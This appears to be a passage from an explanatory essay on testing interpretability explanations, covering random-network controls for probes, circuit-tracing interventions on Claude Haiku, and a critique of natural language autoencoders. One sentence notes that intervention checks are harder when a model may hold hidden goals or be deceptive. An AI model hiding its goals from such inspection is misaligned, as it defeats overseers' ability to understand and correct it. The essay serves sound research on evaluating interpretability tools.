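One test for false discoveries is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a formal test. The researcher scores the explanation of the trained network, scores explanations of B randomised networks in the same way, and computes

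p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If none of 100 random networks scores as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The team applied the test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. They averaged its internal vectors over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a probe at each layer to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The probe did far better than guessing at every layer, but it did not do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn that "awful" indicates a negative sentence without any help from the network's training.

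The original findings held up better in two other experiments. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, BERT's middle layers beat the random networks, but by much less than they beat a baseline that always chose the most common class. In a small model called Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors that enter the model already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 at the last layer, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than 0.38. Training had added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

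Randomising only some layers can show where the model computes something, and using a partly trained network as the control can show when it learned to. Passing the test shows that a result depends on training, but the explanation may still be wrong. In the network with units A and B, the wrong explanation "only A matters" could still score higher on the trained network than on any number of random ones.

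Madsen and colleagues cite a related result for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Randomised versions did as well as fully trained ones on two common measures.

Nobody appears to have run this control on the wing encoder, though it would take little computation. An engineer could give the encoder random weights, fit new interpolants to its four outputs and compare their errors with those of the original interpolants. Pictures of one airfoil at neighbouring angles are nearly identical, so even a random encoder would put them close together. If the new interpolants also did well on the validation pictures, accuracy on those pictures would be poor evidence that the trained encoder had learned anything about aerodynamics.

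### Replacement models in language models

Researchers also explain large language models through substitutes. In circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but has components they can inspect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a case where researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the replacement model, a component associated with Texas became active before the answer, "Austin".

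That alone would explain only the replacement. To test the explanation on the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas component and put one for California in its place. The original model then answered "Sacramento". If the replacement had misrepresented the original's calculation, the predicted change would probably not have appeared. Average errors can't provide this kind of evidence for the wing interpolants.

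Šekrst and Geld regard this as the best available standard but note that it doesn't entirely remove the problem, since the components still belong to the replacement. The experiment also can't rule out a second route directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", because a strong enough push towards California might override it. Tracing each prompt takes a lot of human work, which has encouraged researchers to look for methods that need less of it.

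### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers led by Fraser-Taliente presented in 2026, is one such method and Šekrst and Geld's main target. One copy of a language model turns an internal vector h into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into a vector ĥ. The description takes the place of the latent numbers in an ordinary autoencoder, and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖². For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

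Šekrst and Geld argue that this score measures whether a description identifies the vector, not whether it correctly explains what the vector does. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The second copy may need only the part about words to rebuild the vector. If so, the score would not drop if the claim about softening bad news were deleted, or replaced with a false claim that left the rebuilt vector unchanged.

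The method's developers deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. It worsened more for true claims than for false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld take this pattern as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right vector, and rewards truth only to the extent that true claims tend to be closer. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. However, all the deleted claims were about the model's input text, not what the model was doing with it.

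Šekrst and Geld's argument about what the score can establish is convincing, but their main examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often the descriptions are wrong. The developers also didn't rely on the score alone. In one case, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt vectors from both versions, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this as evidence about the model, but point out that it came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

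They propose making that check routine. If editing a claim does not change the rebuilt vector, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two rebuilt vectors and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. This is harder for hidden goals or deception, because the researcher may not know the model's true goal and several accounts may predict the same change in behaviour.

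### Answering only the questions put to it

Defenders of surrogates can reply that no explanation has to cover everything. A railway map can serve passengers well even though its distances are wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely accepts this. It holds that a network has no single correct explanation, because the right description depends on what someone wants to use it for. But once that person has fixed the questions, the permitted surrogates and the measure of error, there is a fact about which surrogate does best.

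Chang and colleagues can use this reply for their main purpose. They treat the interpolants' accuracy as a reasonable indication of how well a network of rectified linear units could do at best from the same latent points. Average error is the right measure here, and the interpolant and the head need not agree on any particular wing. If an interpolant had an error of 0.05 and the head 0.21, the engineer would know that the head was using its inputs poorly, however differently the two worked. But if the engineer asks why the head gave one wing a ratio of 62, the interpolant's five training pictures provide only a hypothesis about how the head produced it.

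The drawback of narrowing the questions is that it can only increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In the network with units A and B, someone who asks only about normal outputs can use any of the three explanations. If someone removes unit B because "only A matters", the network will still work, since A can produce the output alone. But if a colleague has already removed unit A because "only B matters", the network will stop working.

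People may also draw conclusions from a surrogate that its developers haven't tested. The developers of natural language autoencoders advise readers to look for recurring themes in the descriptions and to check them by other means. But Anthropic's public announcement described the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text", and some news outlets reported that it revealed what AI models were really thinking. Šekrst and Geld recommend using separate fields for the part of a description that identifies a state and the part that explains it, and marking the explanation as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test.
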